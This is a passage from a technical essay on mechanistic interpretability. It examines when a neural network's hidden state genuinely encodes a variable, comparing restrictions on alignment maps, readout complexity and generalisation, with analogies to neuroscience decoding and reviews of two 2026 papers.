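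In the four-input example, h₂ is a copy of p, so the state carries information about p. The remaining network doesn't use this information, but an interchange under the contrived map makes it look as though the network does. The use criterion therefore excludes this encoding only if we test use without relying on that map.

Unrestricted maps also make error hard to define. Suppose a network compares shapes correctly, except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. We might say that it misrepresents this pair. But an algorithm with that exception written into its rule fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network makes no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that misrepresentation is possible only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate abstraction, perhaps because it is simpler.

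*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement that a representation can be wrong, on the grounds that misrepresentation doesn't explain failure by itself. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because doing so makes claims about a state less general.

*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) allows for misrepresentation but does not require the network to use what a state represents. It defines a state h as representing a signal s if a chosen readout π recovers s from h, so that π(h) = s, whatever caused the state. If someone sees a rope but reports a snake, and the report is the chosen readout, their brain state misrepresents the rope as a snake.

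Their experiments use a much stronger readout, which searches for an input whose hidden state matches the given one. They added noise to the hidden states of image and language models and tried to recover the original inputs. In the lower and middle layers of the image model VGG19, they reconstructed images accurately (within a correlation distance of 0.1) even from states at a distance of 0.7 from the original states.

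The definition doesn't determine how long the reader should be, because π can be anything. If π inverts the earlier layers, a state represents everything about the input, and the question is again only whether information is present. If π is the frozen remaining network, a state represents only the output it leads to.

### Five restrictions compared

The table applies five possible restrictions to three false encodings: the lookup-table map from the theorem's proof, the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' network, and the parasite feature that makes gender control a verb's number. The entries are inferences from those examples because nobody appears to have tested the restrictions side by side.

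| Restriction | Lookup-table map | Dormant direction | Gender controlling verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights and no learned map | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Only states close to natural ones | Allowed | Excluded | Sometimes allowed |
| Agreement at every later layer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A limit on the map's complexity | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Success on unseen inputs | Excluded if learned from a sample | Allowed | Allowed |

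We could forbid learned maps, change only whole hidden states or single neurons chosen in advance, and let the frozen network run. Nobody could then choose convenient hidden states or join gender to number. But a network that stores A and B in overlapping sets of neurons would fail the single-neuron test. Swapping whole states doesn't solve this, because it can't separate a variable from its consequences. In the four-input example, changing p also changes h₁, which already holds the answer, so the output changes even though nothing reads p. Under this restriction, the reader's depth no longer creates spurious encodings, but it still determines whether we see a variable that only a distant block reads.

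An unrestricted map can satisfy a requirement that swapped states lie close to states that real inputs produce. The contrived map in the four-input example used states such as (−1, 31). If we divide h₂ by 1,000 in all twelve invented states, this one becomes (−1, 0.031), and each lies within 0.043 of an ordinary state. The answers depend only on h₁, so every interchange still succeeds.

The requirement works better against dormant directions, because it detects that h₂ in that network is 2 when it should always be 0. A parasitic swap can pass it by turning the state for "the man" into one that resembles the state for "the women". The requirement could also reject a real encoding if two variables nearly always occur together, since changing one alone produces an unusual state even if the network reads them separately. The requirement applies at the layer of the swap, so the reader's length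 makes little difference to it.

We could require that, after an interchange, the network has the right values for all of the algorithm's later variables as well as the right output. This would exclude replacements that reach the right answer by skipping steps, such as the autoencoder that wrote the final score directly into the starting state. The theorem's maps would still pass, because the proof constructs a suitable map for each layer. To exclude them, we would have to fix the maps for later layers in advance, but then we might reject a real variable that the network moves to a new direction partway through. With fixed maps, a deeper reader would help, because each additional layer adds a check.

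A limit on the complexity of the mapping could also exclude gerrymandered encodings. Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they relate features of a stimulus, or the layers of an artificial network, to brain activity. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of testing whether an early or a late layer of an image network better predicts activity in a visual area. A powerful mapping could turn the early layer's features into the late layer's, which would erase the difference under study. An alignment map that computes the algorithm itself causes the same problem.

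One proposal is to estimate a mapping's complexity instead of classifying it as linear or non-linear. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) suggests using minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to describe a mapping together with its errors. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* similarly argues that the philosophers' examples in its title fail on grounds of computational complexity.

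None of these proposals specifies how large the limit should be, but untrained networks offer a rough guide. The eight-layer maps that fitted an algorithm to untrained Pythia models clearly exceed any sensible limit. But a strict limit could exclude real encodings. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. No linear map can separate the two. When they wrote, nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. A linear limit could even admit a parasite feature and miss a real variable, which the model might store non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues suggest in *Parasite Features*.

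The right limit on the map's complexity still depends on how much of the network remains. A short remaining network makes spurious maps easier to learn, as in the untrained MLPs, but it can also make a linear map fail on a real variable.

Sutter and colleagues propose in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that generalisation to unseen inputs should play a crucial role. The map in the proof is correct for every possible prompt, so if someone could write it down, it would pass any test on new inputs. The restriction instead excludes maps that nobody could find from a sample, so it limits a map's complexity, measured by how much data is needed to find it.

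The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters. In the untrained language model, new names exposed the spurious map, but new sentences did not. Even new names wouldn't expose the gender parasite, because gender and number both have fairly consistent directions across subjects. A demanding test can also reject a real encoding that has a narrow range. For example, a network might be able to compare shapes but not currencies, and it would still encode whether two shapes are equal. If a map succeeds on genuinely new inputs, the reader's depth matters less, because the map has to rely on something regular in the network and can't assign each case separately.

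### How much work does the reading take?

We could also limit the work the reader does. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, ties explicitness to how quickly a system can retrieve information, and proposes constant-time retrieval as the criterion. In Kirsh's example, "5" gives a number more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3,125", because a reader has to calculate the root. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 can skip the calculation, so explicitness depends on the reader as well as the format.

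Constant time is too loose a standard for transformers. A model uses the same number of layers for every input, so anything thirty remaining layers can compute would count as explicit. The graded version, which counts how much computation the reader needs, is more useful because it separates the amount of computation from how many blocks pass before it happens. In the small network where three blocks did not use v, the fourth needed only one neuron to read it, so v was explicit throughout. Reading the twentieth binary digit of an activation would require thousands of neurons in two blocks, even if those blocks came immediately after the hidden state.

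Neuroscientists often limit the decoder to about what one neuron could compute. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains that if a linear decoder can recover something from a brain area, a single downstream neuron with enough connections to the area could recover it too. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* trained linear classifiers on the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex to tell words from pseudowords. It treats the classifier's weights as synaptic strengths and its threshold as the point at which a neuron fires.

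A linear readout can be too weak a stand-in for the next stage. *Probing artificial neural networks* points out that many computations in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, are non-linear, as are most steps between the layers of language models. Suppose a neuron's response is s·n, where s is the stimulus of interest, n is irrelevant variation, and both are 1 or −1 at random. Its average response is zero for either stimulus. Even with a second neuron whose response is n, a linear readout can't recover s, but multiplying the two responses recovers it exactly. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* describes this kind of irrelevant variation as a general obstacle to linear models of the brain.

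The brain may often avoid the problem by using codes that simple readers can decode. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) proves that in a broad class of networks, linear readouts can approximate smooth non-linear functions of the encoded variables, though the code may need one more dimension than it would for a non-linear readout.

A linear decoder can also find information that the brain doesn't use. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) discusses brain-scan studies in which classifiers decode motion better from visual area V1 than from area MT, even though most MT cells encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of V1 cells do. This is probably because of a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which has little to do with how V1 encodes motion. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) therefore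 separates decoders that only measure information from models of how later brain areas read it.

### Constraints from two 2026 papers

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask how far we can change a description of a hidden state without changing what interventions on it mean. Their "blocks" are groups of coordinates, and each block stands for one concept. They prove that a change of description preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it re-describes each block separately and then, at most, rearranges the coordinates.

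For example, suppose two binary variables x₁ and x₂ are separate groups, and we replace x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and keep x₂ as y₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁ instead of setting one variable to a fixed value, and recovering x₁ requires both y₁ and y₂.

We can use the theorem to check whether a new description mixes concepts we have already located, but we can't use it to check whether we located them correctly. If we started with single neurons as the groups, it would exclude the harmless rotation in the shapes network along with contrived maps, and it would preserve a contrived grouping if we started with one. It also allows any invertible function within a group, however complex.

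In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without specifying the algorithm. They generate variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden states into another's. If the networks use the same algorithm, a network should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other network's variants.

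They tried this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier work had found that the two families use different circuits.

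The score wouldn't directly identify a gerrymandered encoding, because it compares whole networks, not individual variables. It also favors linear similarity, and researchers need to know which components matter before they can make the variants.

The variants suggest another restriction, which neither paper proposes. Before fitting any map, we could remove the parts of the hidden state that don't affect the remaining network's output. In the four-input example, this means setting h₂ to zero, which never changes the answer. Inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) then have the same hidden state, so no map can recover which value of p a source had, and the algorithm that copies p fails under every map. A distributed encoding that the network uses would remain, because we would remove only what doesn't affect the output.

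In a real network, we would again have to decide how small an effect to disregard. The procedure could also delete a backup that matters only when another component fails. It would exclude the gender parasite only if we looked at the verb alone, because the model needs gender for its pronouns. What we remove also depends on which blocks we count as the reader.
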